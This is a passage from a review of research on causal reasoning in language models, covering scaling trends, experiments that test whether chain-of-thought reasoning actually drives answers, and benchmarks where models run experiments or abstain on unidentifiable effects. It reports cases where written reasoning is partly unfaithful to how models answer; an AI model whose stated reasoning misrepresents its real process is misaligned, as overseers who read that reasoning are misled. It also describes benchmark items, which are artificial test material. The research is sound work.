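| *Nuance Matters*, agreement with own ranking | Gemma | 2, 7 | 0.00, 0.09 |
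| | Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 | −0.03, 0.07, 0.23 |
| | Phi-3 | 3.8, 7.4, 14 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.36 |
| | Llama 3 | 8, 70 | 0.27, 0.59 |
| Liu and colleagues, judging explanations when both statements are true | Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | 0.01, 0.23, 0.35, 0.43, 0.53, 0.55, 0.55 |
| | Qwen3 | 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 0.44, 0.52, 0.54, 0.55, 0.55 |
| | Llama 3.1 to 3.3 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | −0.01, 0.21, 0.38, 0.50 |
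| | Phi-4 | 4, 14 | 0.43, 0.55 |
| | Gemma 3 | 4, 12, 27 | 0.32, 0.43, 0.37 |
| *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, CRASS mediators | Qwen-VL | 2, 4, 8 | 20.3, 22.1, 26.7 |
| The same, CRASS counterfactual outcomes | Qwen-VL | 2, 4, 8 | 16.5, 18.7, 23.6 |
| *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, presence of a cause | Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 | 28.7%, then no better than chance (33.3%) |
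| The same, absence of a cause | Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 | 53.5%, then above chance (50%) |

Most of the rows cover only two or three model sizes, which is too few to show the shape of a trend. The measures also have different zero points and ceilings, so their results cannot be pooled. Only some of them test consistency. The explanation-judging task measures accuracy, and the ranking test compares a model with its own earlier writing rather than with a single causal structure.

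Extrapolating from smaller models can be badly wrong, as the longest row shows. Between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, the Qwen2.5 scores rise by an average of 0.36 for each tenfold increase in size. Continuing that trend in a straight line would give the 72-billion-parameter model a score of 0.79, but it scored 0.55, the same as a model less than half its size. Yu and Zhou's renaming gaps also showed no clear trend among larger models.

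The nearest thing to a fitted law comes from materials science. *Mechanisms of Matter* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models on multiple-choice questions about hypotheses in materials synthesis and fitted

accuracy = 0.069 × log₁₀(size) + 0.464

where size must be in billions of parameters, since otherwise the formula would give accuracies above 100%. Each tenfold increase adds about 7 points. To reach 90%, the formula would require roughly two million billion parameters, so it is a description of the models tested and no guide to distant ones. It also measures whether models pick the right hypothesis, which they could do without their answers fitting one causal model.

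Pooling models from many families gives more data points but reintroduces confounding. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) tested 112 models on whether they recognize that a quantity stays the same when its appearance changes, as when someone pours water into a taller glass. Size accounted for 2% of the variation in accuracy on these questions and 24% on control questions where the quantity did change. The researchers suggest that larger models mostly become more inclined to answer that something has changed, which raises their scores on the controls without any better understanding of the physical process. However, differences in training between families could also hide a real effect of size.

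## Experiments that alter the written reasoning

Researchers measure how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answers change. Early results suggested that the largest models depend less on their written reasoning than mid-sized ones do. Larger models' higher accuracy explains part of that trend. Later experiments found that dependence rises with size on some tasks and falls on others.

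### Direct and indirect effects

A question can affect a model's answer directly or through the reasoning text. Mediation analysis measures these two effects separately. Paul, West and colleagues (2024) applied it to twelve language models in *Making Reasoning Matter*.

One of their questions is whether the god Poseidon is similar to Vulcan, and an altered version replaces Vulcan with Neptune. For the original question, GPT-4 wrote that Poseidon and Vulcan represent different elements. For the altered one, it wrote that Poseidon and Neptune are both gods of the sea. To measure the direct effect, an experimenter changes the question but keeps the original reasoning. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps the original question but uses the reasoning written for the altered one. If a model still answers that Poseidon and Vulcan are not similar after reading about two sea gods,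 the reasoning had no influence on that answer.

Let A(z, x) be a model's accuracy when it gets question z together with text x, where 0 marks the originals and 1 the altered versions. Then

direct effect = A(z₀, x₀) − A(z₁, x₀)

indirect effect = A(z₀, x₀) − A(z₀, x₁)

A model that gets 90% of questions right with the matching text and 50% with the swapped text has an indirect effect of 40 points. The indirect and direct effects can add up to more than the model's accuracy, because a model that goes wrong whenever the question and text disagree will score high on both. On a set of causal questions, GPT-4 had an accuracy of 72.5%, an indirect effect of 29 points and a direct effect of 48 points.

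### Ways to change the text

The simplest change is to cut the reasoning short and make the model answer from what is left. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the missing part. Researchers can also plant an error in one step, but a correct answer then doesn't show whether the model ignored the error or fixed it. A model that can keep writing has more opportunity to correct the error than one that has to answer immediately.

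A harsher method damages the reasoning throughout. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, replaced the numbers in mathematical reasoning with random ones and negated the last third of the statements in logical arguments. They also supplied correct worked solutions to test whether these improved the answers. The most controlled method edits an intermediate result in a task where a fixed rule determines the answer from that result, so the experimenter knows what the new answer should be.

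All of these methods produce text that the model did not write and might never write. The model's answer can change because the altered text is unusual, regardless of its content, so some researchers also test paraphrases that keep the meaning.

### Measuring a loss of confidence

A planted error may shake a model's confidence without changing its answer. One way to detect this is the drop in the log-probability of the original answer:

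log P(answer | question, original text) − log P(answer | question, altered text)

If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the drop is about 0.25, although the model still answers yes.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use a related measure. They take the margin between the model's raw scores for the correct answer and for the best wrong one, and calculate the percentage of that margin that disappears when they corrupt a step. For a yes/no question, the margin is the logarithm of the odds. It falls from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in the example, a loss of 61%. A loss above 100% means that a wrong answer has overtaken the correct one. (Ye and colleagues also divide the margins by the typical spread of a model's scores to make models comparable, but the divisor is the same before and after,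 so it cancels.)

On school arithmetic, the margin fell by more than 96% for both Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. On a set of logic puzzles, it fell by 84% for Llama and 21% for DeepSeek but grew by 52.5% for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma got 99% of these puzzles right, and corrupting its reasoning made it more confident in the correct answer. Because the experiment also deleted everything after the corrupted step, these figures combine the effect of the error with the effect of the missing text.

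### Size and accuracy

Lanham and colleagues compared models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). ("Faithfulness" is the usual term for a match between a model's written reasoning and its actual reasoning.) To compare sizes, they measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. This required less computation than their experiments that truncated the reasoning or added errors to it, and it tracked the results of those experiments. Across eight multiple-choice tests, reasoning changed the answer most often at 13 billion parameters and less often in larger models. This suggested that people who want reasoning they can trust might have to use a less capable model.

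Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with open models. In the Llama 2 family, reasoning changed fewer answers as models grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the much smaller Pythia models, the share of changed answers peaked at about 1 billion parameters. But the weakest Pythia models tended to choose the same letter whatever the question, so their answers stayed the same regardless of the written reasoning. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each model's score by how often it chose the same letter after they shuffled the options. The Pythia curve mostly flattened, while the Llama 2 trend remained. The corrected scores followed accuracy closely, with an R² of 0.74, compared with 0.025 before the correction.

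The correction itself creates some of that relationship. It divides a model's score by how often the model gives the same letter after the options are shuffled. With four options, a model that always answers correctly gives the same letter about a quarter of the time, because the right option usually moves, so its score is multiplied by about four. A model that always answers A gives the same letter every time, so its score doesn't change.

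The uncorrected measure also depends arithmetically on accuracy. If a model is right 50% of the time without reasoning and 80% with it, reasoning must change between 30% and 70% of its answers. If a second model goes from 90% to 95%, reasoning must change between 5% and 15% of its answers. The upper limit is 15% because the second model must be right both times on at least 85% of questions. The more accurate model will therefore look less dependent on its text, however it arrives at its answers.

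An unchanged answer also doesn't show that the model ignored its written reasoning, because the comparison only tests whether that reasoning was necessary. A pupil who might well have passed an exam without tutoring could still have used what she learned from it. Newer models solve harder problems without visible reasoning, so on a fixed set of questions their measured dependence on it will tend to fall, whether or not they use what they write.

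Accuracy has the opposite influence on the indirect effect that Paul and colleagues measured. Higher accuracy allows a larger effect, because a model cannot lose more accuracy than it has. Paul and colleagues compared ChatGPT with GPT-4, using reasoning that each model wrote itself. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Questions | ChatGPT accuracy | ChatGPT indirect effect | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 indirect effect |
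|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | 69.2 | 15.3 | 93.5 | 40.0 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 70.1 | 56.3 | 81.1 | 21.0 |
| Causal understanding | 58.8 | 21.1 | 72.5 | 29.1 |

On the causal questions, GPT-4's indirect effect is 8 points larger than ChatGPT's, but it is a similar share of accuracy for both models (36% for ChatGPT and 40% for GPT-4). On arithmetic, the order does reverse, and GPT-4 has the smaller effect. This partly reflects good error-checking, since GPT-4 often treated steps taken from another problem as mistaken and wrote correct ones.

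Paul and colleagues also report that dependence increases between 7 and 70 billion parameters, but they compare a Llama 2 model with a Llama 3 model, which differ in more than size. The indirect effect rose from 27.5 to 57.2 points on arithmetic and from 2.3 to 8.0 on the causal questions, and hardly changed on general knowledge. Training can matter at least as much as size, since the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter model showed an effect of only 1.4 points on arithmetic. The effect also shrank as problems got longer. For Llama 3, it fell from 67 points on two-step problems to 38 on six-step problems, though the model was probably also less accurate on the longer problems and so had less accuracy to lose.

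### Which arrows are present

Bao and colleagues draw a model's causal graph by testing what affects its answers. They add an arrow from the written reasoning to the answer if changing the reasoning has a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They add an arrow from the instructions to the answer if accuracy changes significantly when they keep the reasoning the same but reword the instructions or add a hint that names a wrong answer. In the ideal graph, only the written reasoning has an arrow to the answer.

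One study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models on six tasks in mathematics and logic. Only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and task had the ideal causal graph, and all four involved GPT models. On the addition task, about 65% of GPT-3.5's incorrect workings and 74% of GPT-4's still ended in the correct sum.

Bao and colleagues conclude that a larger size alone does not strengthen the causal structure. Their results support this for the ideal graph, but the reasoning text had a significant effect on the answer in more tasks for the larger Llama model. It did so in four of the six tasks for the 70-billion-parameter model and two for the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model's graphs still fell short of the ideal in those four tasks because its answers also depended on the instructions. The number of tasks did not rise steadily across the four models, as GPT-3.5's text had an effect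 in five tasks and GPT-4's in three.

A follow-up paper, *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), found the ideal graph in 63% of cases for reasoning models and 30% for ordinary ones. The paper attributes the difference to RLVR. Of three 32-billion-parameter models built on the same base, the one trained mainly with RLVR had the ideal graph on five of six tasks. The other two, which learned by imitating given answers or another model's reasoning, had it on three.

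Fu and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with RLVR on mathematics problems and tested it before and after. The number of tasks with the ideal graph rose from one to four, and all three gains occurred because a misleading hint in the instructions no longer had a significant effect. The effect of scrambling the text fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7% of the largest possible loss. RLVR made this model harder to mislead, but on average it did not make the model depend more on its text.

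When RLVR started from a version of the model without instruction training, the average effect of the text did rise, from 41% to 65%. About two thirds of that increase came from addition, where the effect rose from 5% to 98%. The evidence that RLVR strengthens the link between text and answer is therefore mixed, and it comes from small models.

The graphs also depend on details of the test. Of the 24 combinations of model and task that appear in both studies, seven have different graphs. The follow-up used fewer kinds of intervention, which may explain some of the differences. Whether an effect is significant enough to count as an arrow also depends on the number of questions. An effect of 7.1% on a test with 204 questions did not count, while an effect of 8.3% on a test with 600 questions did.

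DeepSeek-R1, one of the reasoning models, first writes a long passage of thinking and then a shorter set of steps. Scrambling the thinking lowered its accuracy by less than 2 points on every task, while scrambling the steps lowered it by 7 to 72 points. These results don't rule out that the thinking affected the answers through the steps, because Fu and colleagues kept the steps fixed while they scrambled the thinking.

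### Editing intermediate results

Scrambled text doesn't imply any particular answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using four tasks in which the intermediate result determines the answer. In one, a model marks a chemistry answer by deciding whether each of six to eight statements is true of it, then adds up the points. In another, it records the value of each variable as a short program runs, then gives the output. The researchers reversed one of the true-or-false decisions or changed a variable's value, then checked whether the model's new answer followed from the edited version.

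They tested twelve models from four families, with built-in reasoning switched off. On three of the tasks, the share of cases in which the answer followed from the intermediate result both before and after it was edited was, on average, 18 to 24 percentage points lower than the share in which it did so before the edit. For the six Qwen3 models, the table gives the percentage of answers that followed from the intermediate result.

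| Parameters (billions) | Chemistry, before editing | Chemistry, after editing | Program, before editing | Program, after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 44 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 4 | 92 | 74 | 48 | 22 |
| 8 | 63 | 71 | 55 | 35 |
| 14 | 82 | 77 | 54 | 27 |
| 32 | 85 | 86 | 66 | 27 |
| 235 | 83 | 83 | 74 | 17 |

On the chemistry task, larger models mostly follow the edited marks more often. On the programming task, larger models are better at writing a record that agrees with their answer, but the largest model is the least likely to follow an edited record. The results probably differ because a capable model can work out the program's output without the record, since the prompt still contains the program and its input. Guessing a chemistry mark without adding up the points is much harder, and models managed it only 27% of the time.

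Model size has no single effect on how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. Larger models are better at applying a rule to the text and also better at answering without it, and which ability matters more depends on the task. Ignoring an edit can also be correct. A model that ignores a false value in the record gives the program's true output, but a teacher who had corrected one of the chemistry marks by hand would want the total to change.

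Somov and colleagues found that models followed edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that corrected one. But the researchers could only correct cases that the model had got wrong, and those cases were probably harder.

They also had a program apply the rule, so the model only had to pass on the edited result. The gap between the scores with and without editing fell below 3 points in most cases, which the researchers take as a sign that models mainly had trouble with the calculation. But the program also removes the model's chance to answer from the original question, so this result can't show whether the earlier failures came from bad arithmetic or from bypassing the text. For the programming task, the researchers themselves favour the second explanation.

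### Harder questions

If models use their written reasoning only when they need it, they should depend on it more when questions are hard for them. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by corrupting one step in a correct solution, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue. The percentages below are for Gemma-2-9B.

| Questions | Accuracy without interference | Wrong answer after the planted error |
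|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| Academic and general knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9 | 40.9 |

The arithmetic problems had altered numbers, while the other questions had misleading statements, such as one confidently asserting a wrong answer. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of error type, Jia and Mu also tested misleading statements on school arithmetic, where they led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases, and altered numbers on a harder set of arithmetic problems, where they did so in 64.5%. Difficulty accounted for nearly all of the variation that their statistical model could explain.

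A model can give a wrong answer without having followed the planted error. On a hard question, it may have only slightly preferred the right answer, so any disturbance could change its answer. However, words from the planted error reappeared more often in continuations that ended in a wrong answer, which suggests that the model had adopted at least some of the false content.

A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, carried fewer errors through to the answer, and difficulty had less effect. Jia and Mu attribute this to reinforcement learning, although Fu and colleagues say the same model was trained by supervised fine-tuning. Under either kind of training, a model that checks its work looks less dependent on its written reasoning in this kind of test.

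Their results also matter for comparing models of different sizes, because the same questions are easier for a larger model, so it should depend less on its written reasoning unless the questions are made harder to match.

### Steps after the answer has settled

A model's answer can also depend more on some parts of its reasoning than on others. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, truncated reasoning after every sentence and recorded the model's answer and its confidence in that answer. They tested three recent open models on mathematics, logic and science problems, and kept only cases in which reasoning had clearly changed the model's confidence.

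Confidence usually rose in one jump. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the text for a Gemma 4 model and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the problems. After the jump, the models often expressed doubts and rechecked their work, but their confidence in the final answer stayed high.

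Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems, either before or after the jump.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, alterations before the jump | Answer unchanged, alterations after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They call the later steps "epiphenomenal", meaning that they accompany the answer without influencing it. That is too strong, because altering half of the later numbers still changed 28% of the answers. The comparison also favours their conclusion. When they altered the later numbers, the model could still rely on the intact earlier reasoning, but when they altered the earlier numbers, they deleted the later text, which the model might have used to recover.

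Rechecking is valuable when it finds a mistake, and otherwise it leaves the answer as it was. Even so, when Scalena and colleagues used the model's internal activity to detect the jump and ended the reasoning there, they cut the text by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

Ye and colleagues put the most influential step later, at 70% to 85% of the way through. They measured which step did the most damage when corrupted, which may not be the step where the answer first settles. Their arithmetic solutions also had only about six steps, so if influence peaks at the fifth, only one later step could be redundant.

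### Changing the model's internal state

Another weakness of text editing is that the model can see the edit. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) left the text alone and changed the model's internal representation of it. Their puzzles consist of invented facts of the form "The r of X is Y". The model has to follow a chain of two to six facts and write down each intermediate name.

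For each step, the researchers made a second version of the puzzle in which that step led to a different name. They recorded the model's internal activity as it wrote the new name, then copied that activity into the original run where the model had written the old name. If the model used the step, its final answer should switch to the one the new name implies.

Copying internal activity to the chosen place in Qwen3-4B switched the answer to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for copying it to a random place. Editing the visible name on the same puzzles switched the answer in 88.2% of cases. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rates were 54.8% with the internal change and 67.6% with the visible one. The smaller model's rate with the internal change fell from 68.4% on two-step puzzles to 29.7% on six-step ones, while the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%.

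Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much models use their reasoning, but their internal test could equally understate it. They copied activity into only one of the model's stacked layers at a time, so the model could still pick up the old name from lower layers when processing later words. When they used the same technique on the underlying fact in the prompt, which the model has to use, the answer switched only 83% of the time. Measured against that limit, the influence of the stated steps is close to the most this test could show.

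The model with 4 billion parameters depended more on its written reasoning than the one with 1.7 billion, which conflicts with the idea that larger models depend less on their text. These puzzles require a model to keep track of several invented names, and a small model may not be able to do that without writing them down. But the comparison covers only two models, and the smaller one produced usable solutions to fewer than half of the puzzles.

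Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, remove internal features instead of replacing them. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into many features, of which only a few are active at once. They record which features are active just as the model answers a question directly, and which are active as it answers after reasoning. Then they delete the features common to both from the direct run and measure how far the probability of the answer falls:

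Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features deleted)

Deleting the shared features lowered the probability considerably, while deleting the same number of other active features did almost nothing. The effect was usually greatest in the middle to late layers. Wang and colleagues report that larger models within a family show larger effects overall, based on pairs of Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The amount of feature overlap predicted the size of the effect poorly, with high overlap raising the chance of a large effect by only 8% relative to the average.

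But a large Δp doesn't show that the model used its written reasoning. The experiment included only questions on which both runs gave the same answer, so the shared features may include some that just represent that answer. Deleting those would make the answer less likely even if the model had never read its own text. The experiment identifies what the two ways of answering have in common, but testing whether the text influenced the answer still requires altering the text.

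### Training models to follow their text

Paul and colleagues developed a training method called FRODO to increase this dependence. It uses two small models, one to write the reasoning and one to answer from it. The writer learns to prefer correct reasoning to altered reasoning that leads elsewhere. The answering model learns to give the right answer when the reasoning is correct and a different one when it is altered. If x′ is the altered reasoning for question z, and y′ is the answer it leads to, the second part of the training minimises

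−log P(y′ | z, x′)

A further term makes the model favour the right answer more strongly after correct reasoning than after altered reasoning.

In a 3-billion-parameter T5 model, FRODO produced a larger indirect effect than ordinary fine-tuning on written reasoning: 39.9 points versus 32.2 on general-knowledge questions, and 31.2 versus 29.2 on questions about physical relationships. Without the training on altered reasoning, FRODO's figures were 34.6 and 28.7. FRODO also improved a smaller T5 model's accuracy by about 5 points on each of four tests.

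A model trained in this way learns to follow altered reasoning, so it also learns to give wrong answers when its reasoning is wrong. The same is true of the model that Akter and colleagues trained to be sensitive to its own reasoning. Such training helps people who want to inspect or correct a model's reasoning, provided that they catch the errors.

Somov and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer answers that followed an edited intermediate result. On the chemistry task, the share of cases in which its answers followed from the marks both before and after editing rose from 52% to 73%. On a fact-checking task, training made the model more accurate and more consistent with its own checklist, but no more likely to change its verdict when the checklist was edited. Accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, and the share of answers that agreed with the unedited checklist rose from 72% to 93%, but the share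 that agreed both before and after editing fell from 31% to 29%.

### Dependence and consistency across answers

That fact-checking result is about agreement within a single response. None of these experiments tested consistency across answers, which requires several responses to fit one causal model. A language model can follow its written reasoning every time and still contradict itself if it uses the formula for observation in one answer and the formula for intervention in the next. It can also give consistent answers that don't depend on the written reasoning.

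A model's dependence score is therefore not evidence for or against its consistency. The two could still be connected in practice. If a model writes down the school's pass rates with everyone tutored and with nobody tutored, and follows its text, then asking it to subtract one from the other should produce an effect that fits them. Having the earlier answers written down doesn't help a model that ignores its text in this way.

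An experimenter could test both properties at once by asking a model for the two pass rates and the effect in one conversation, then changing the first pass rate in the text from 0.5 to 0.6. A model that relies on the text should give the effect as 0.3, while one that answers from the original table should still give 0.2 and might point out that 0.6 is wrong.

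## Tests in which models gather their own causal evidence

The questions in the earlier tests came with everything needed to answer them. A head teacher who wonders whether tutoring works has no such table to read. She has to decide what to find out, and she could compare last year's tutored and untutored pupils or allocate this year's places by lottery. A language model that does this kind of work goes round a loop:

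1. It chooses something to observe or to change.
2. It works out what the result implies and revises its view of the causes.
3. It decides whether to investigate further.
4. It acts, or recommends an action.

Suppose a model notes that keen pupils sign up for tutoring more often, then compares volunteers with everyone else anyway. Given its own view of the school, that is a poor choice of evidence. It could also run the lottery, find an effect of 0.2, and go on using the 0.44 from last year's pupils, which is a wrong update. Or it could conclude that tutoring works better than smaller classes and then recommend smaller classes. In all of these cases, the model's behaviour fits a different causal structure from the one it has described. (A bad experiment isn't always a contradiction, since the model may simply not know which experiment would help.)

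Experiments also provide evidence about the effects of interventions. By the causal hierarchy theorem, observations alone are usually not enough to determine those effects. Lampinen and colleagues argued that models can learn how to experiment just by reading about experiments, but a model still has to experiment well on an unfamiliar system.

### Repairing a greenhouse

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACED-Repair, a test built from simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output has dropped. (This Chen is not the one behind CounterBench.) A hidden structural causal model drives each system. The language model sees about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals, and has 15 experiments to find a fix. It can record 400 units as they currently run, or set any controls to any values on a fresh batch of 400. It can also run code on the data.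 The researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses is little help.

In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at about 12.1 pulses a day, far below the best setting of 25.6. The shortfall locks up nutrients in the soil and damages the leaves. A good investigation might start by observing a batch of plants without changing any controls. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield in this batch, but only because a hidden factor, the planting cohort, affects all three. The model can't tell from these correlations which control to change, so it tests controls one at a time. When it raises irrigation to 20 pulses and changes nothing else, yield goes up. It then tries higher settings to find the peak.

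At 25.6 pulses, yield rises from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre per week. A program simulates the recommended fix and scores it as

(yield with the fix − yield with no change) / (yield with the best fix − yield with no change)

The fix passes if it scores at least 0.9, which here requires a yield of about 1,005. A model that found the right control but only reached a yield of 950 would score 0.74 and fail.

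The model also has to explain the problem. It should name dead leaf tissue as the sign of the hidden cause, list temperature and moisture as false leads, and state that more irrigation helps. These three parts count equally and must average at least 0.8, so naming the wrong sign is enough to fail. Chen and colleagues accept a repair only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

### Where the investigations stop

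GPT-6 Astra's repairs passed 43% of the time, averaged over three runs on 54 systems, compared with 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models scored below 4%. The researchers could score every experiment as if it were the final answer, so they know how far each investigation got. The table gives percentages of systems in each model's first run.

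| Model | Tested a useful control by itself | Also in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 63 | 33 | 33 | 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 59 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
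| Qwen3.5-9B | 22 | 20 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The weakest models seldom tested a useful control. The GPT-6 models nearly always did, and when they failed, it was mostly because they missed the right dose or a second control. Opus more often failed to try a useful control in the direction that helps. That direction is easy to get wrong when the correlation in the observed data points the other way.

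Size explains little of this within the Claude family. Haiku, the small model, tested useful controls slightly more often than Opus and found almost as many working fixes. With 54 systems, each figure has a standard error of up to 7 points. GPT-6.1 Sol's acceptance rate was 43%, 22% and 31% in its three runs.

No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in one of 18 attempts. The models did equally badly on systems where a treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, which also have a second cause to fix. Opus wrote exactly the right subgroup policy three times but left out the other fix each of those times. One explanation is that models stop looking once they find a cause that accounts for part of the loss.

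Careful testing may be enough to fix the simpler systems without much causal insight. Chen and colleagues also wrote a short program that ranks the controls by their correlation with output, then tests the top three in both directions. It fixed 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra, but it couldn't explain its fixes well and never solved the two-cause systems.

Some failures come from poor record-keeping. Normally a model sees only its latest result and its own notes from the previous turn, though it can also run code on the stored data. When the models were shown the full history, GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 4% to 19%, while GPT-6.1 Sol's stayed the same. Doubling the number of experiments raised Opus's rate from 17% to 30%. A model with perfect causal reasoning could still fail because of bad notes or a slow search, and the researchers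 say that separating these causes would take further experiments.

### Acting on the evidence

Models that had run a working fix recommended it 95% of the time. They ignored evidence more often in a companion test, ACED-Query, which gives the model the causal question and leaves it to collect data. In one task, the model must improve early detection of a disorder without increasing false positives. An expanded blood panel does this, raising early detection from 64.5% to 88.6%, but the model can only know that if it compares both outcomes.

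A language model read the records of these investigations and marked the turns that produced strong evidence for the right answer. When models had no limit on turns, 91% of the investigations that found such evidence ended in the right answer, but 35% of the failed investigations had found it too. Both figures would hold if, for example, 80 of 100 investigations found strong evidence and about 7 of those 80 were among roughly 21 failures. The marking was imperfect, matching a human's on 85% of a sample of 48 turns.

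Skill at answering a stated question did not carry over to repair. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored up to 90% on the main part of ACED-Query but fixed almost nothing in ACED-Repair. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repair, scored 77% on ACED-Query with one set of instructions and 41% with another that split planning, coding and interpretation into separate stages. A model's score in such tests therefore depends partly on the software around the model.

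### When the data can't answer the question

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gives each model tables of data and a story that describes a causal structure. The model can run any analysis on the data but can't choose experiments. A hidden causal model generated the data, so the researchers know the true effects. They also used standard algorithms to check whether an effect could be determined from the data, given the story's causal graph. If it couldn't, the correct answer is to abstain.

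In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Farmers irrigate only if the subsidy is high enough and the subsoil is permeable. Permeability, which nobody has measured, also affects erosion directly. The model has to list the variables that an analyst must not adjust for when estimating irrigation's average effect on erosion, or answer that the data can't identify this effect.

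The subsidy looks like a way out. It changes who irrigates and has no other route to erosion, which makes it what economists call an instrument. Suppose half the fields have permeable subsoil, and that a high subsidy gets all of those irrigated and a low one none. If average erosion is 1 tonne per hectare higher under the high subsidy, dividing by the change in irrigation gives

1 / 0.5 = 2 tonnes per hectare

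This is the effect on permeable fields only. No farmer irrigates the others, so irrigation might add 2 tonnes there, which would make the average over all fields 2, or it might add 10, which would make the average 6. The data would look the same either way, so the right answer is that the average effect can't be identified from the data.

The most common reasoning error, usually involving an instrument, was to claim that the data identified an effect when they did not. The models had understood the stories, since they drew the causal graph exactly right in 606 of 612 attempts when asked. But some of the errors may be differences of convention, because economists often report an instrument's estimate and assume that the effect is similar everywhere. More than a quarter of the scenes in the easier exam have this structure.

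Leban and colleagues had twelve models take each of two exams three times. The easier exam has 100 tasks in proportions modelled on real studies, and the harder one has 200 tasks, most with very noisy measurements. Pass rates cover questions with discrete answers, including whether to abstain. For most numerical answers, the error is the distance from the true value divided by one plus the magnitude of that value.

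| Model | Pass rate, easier exam (%) | Pass rate, harder exam (%) | Median numerical error, harder exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 90.4 | 0.155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6 | 85.4 | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5 | 83.9 | 0.140 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8 | 73.0 | 0.121 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 0.437 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 66.5 | 57.6 | 0.375 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2 | 47.4 | 1.022 |

(Safety refusals lowered Claude Fable 5.1's result on the easier exam. The researchers screened out scenes that triggered them before they assembled the harder one.)

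GPT-6 Astra's lead on the easier exam comes mostly from abstaining at the right times. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 98% of the discrete questions right when an answer existed and it gave one. On questions where it abstained or should have, it was correct only 48% of the time, compared with 96% for Astra. Stronger models were also more consistent across runs. Astra passed 94% of a fixed set of questions in all three runs, while Gemma passed only 41% in all three and 79% in at least one.

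These results separate the kinds of failure better than the repair task does. On discrete questions, the main weakness was in causal reasoning, specifically deciding whether the data could answer the question. Statistical estimation suffered most from noisy measurements. In the harder exam, median errors were five to fifteen times larger at the highest noise level than at the lowest. Models were also overconfident. Three-quarters of the 95% intervals that missed the true effect were centred near it but too narrow. Failures to run the tools were the least common.

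### Designing a study without running it

In *InterveneBench* (2026), Shi, Shi and colleagues tested only the planning stage, using 744 published studies of real policies. A model reads about a policy, such as a tax cut, and proposes a way to measure its effect, but collects no data. A language model then awards marks, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each part of the proposal that matches the published study's design.

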